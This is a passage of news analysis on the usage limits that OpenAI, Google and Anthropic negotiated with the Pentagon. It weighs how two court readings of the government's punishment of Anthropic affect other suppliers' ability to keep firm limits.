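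Rivals may have secured similar limits easily, however, because these were mostly ones the Pentagon could accept. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so officials gave up little by putting that in writing. Google's version may not bind the government at all.

How far rivals can push for stricter limits depends partly on which court is right about why the government punished Anthropic. If it did so because Anthropic criticised it in public, as Lin found, a supplier might keep firm limits by negotiating them quietly. If the refusal itself was enough, as the appeals judges' April order suggests, any company that insists on a limit the Pentagon dislikes risks the same exclusion, even if it negotiates quietly.
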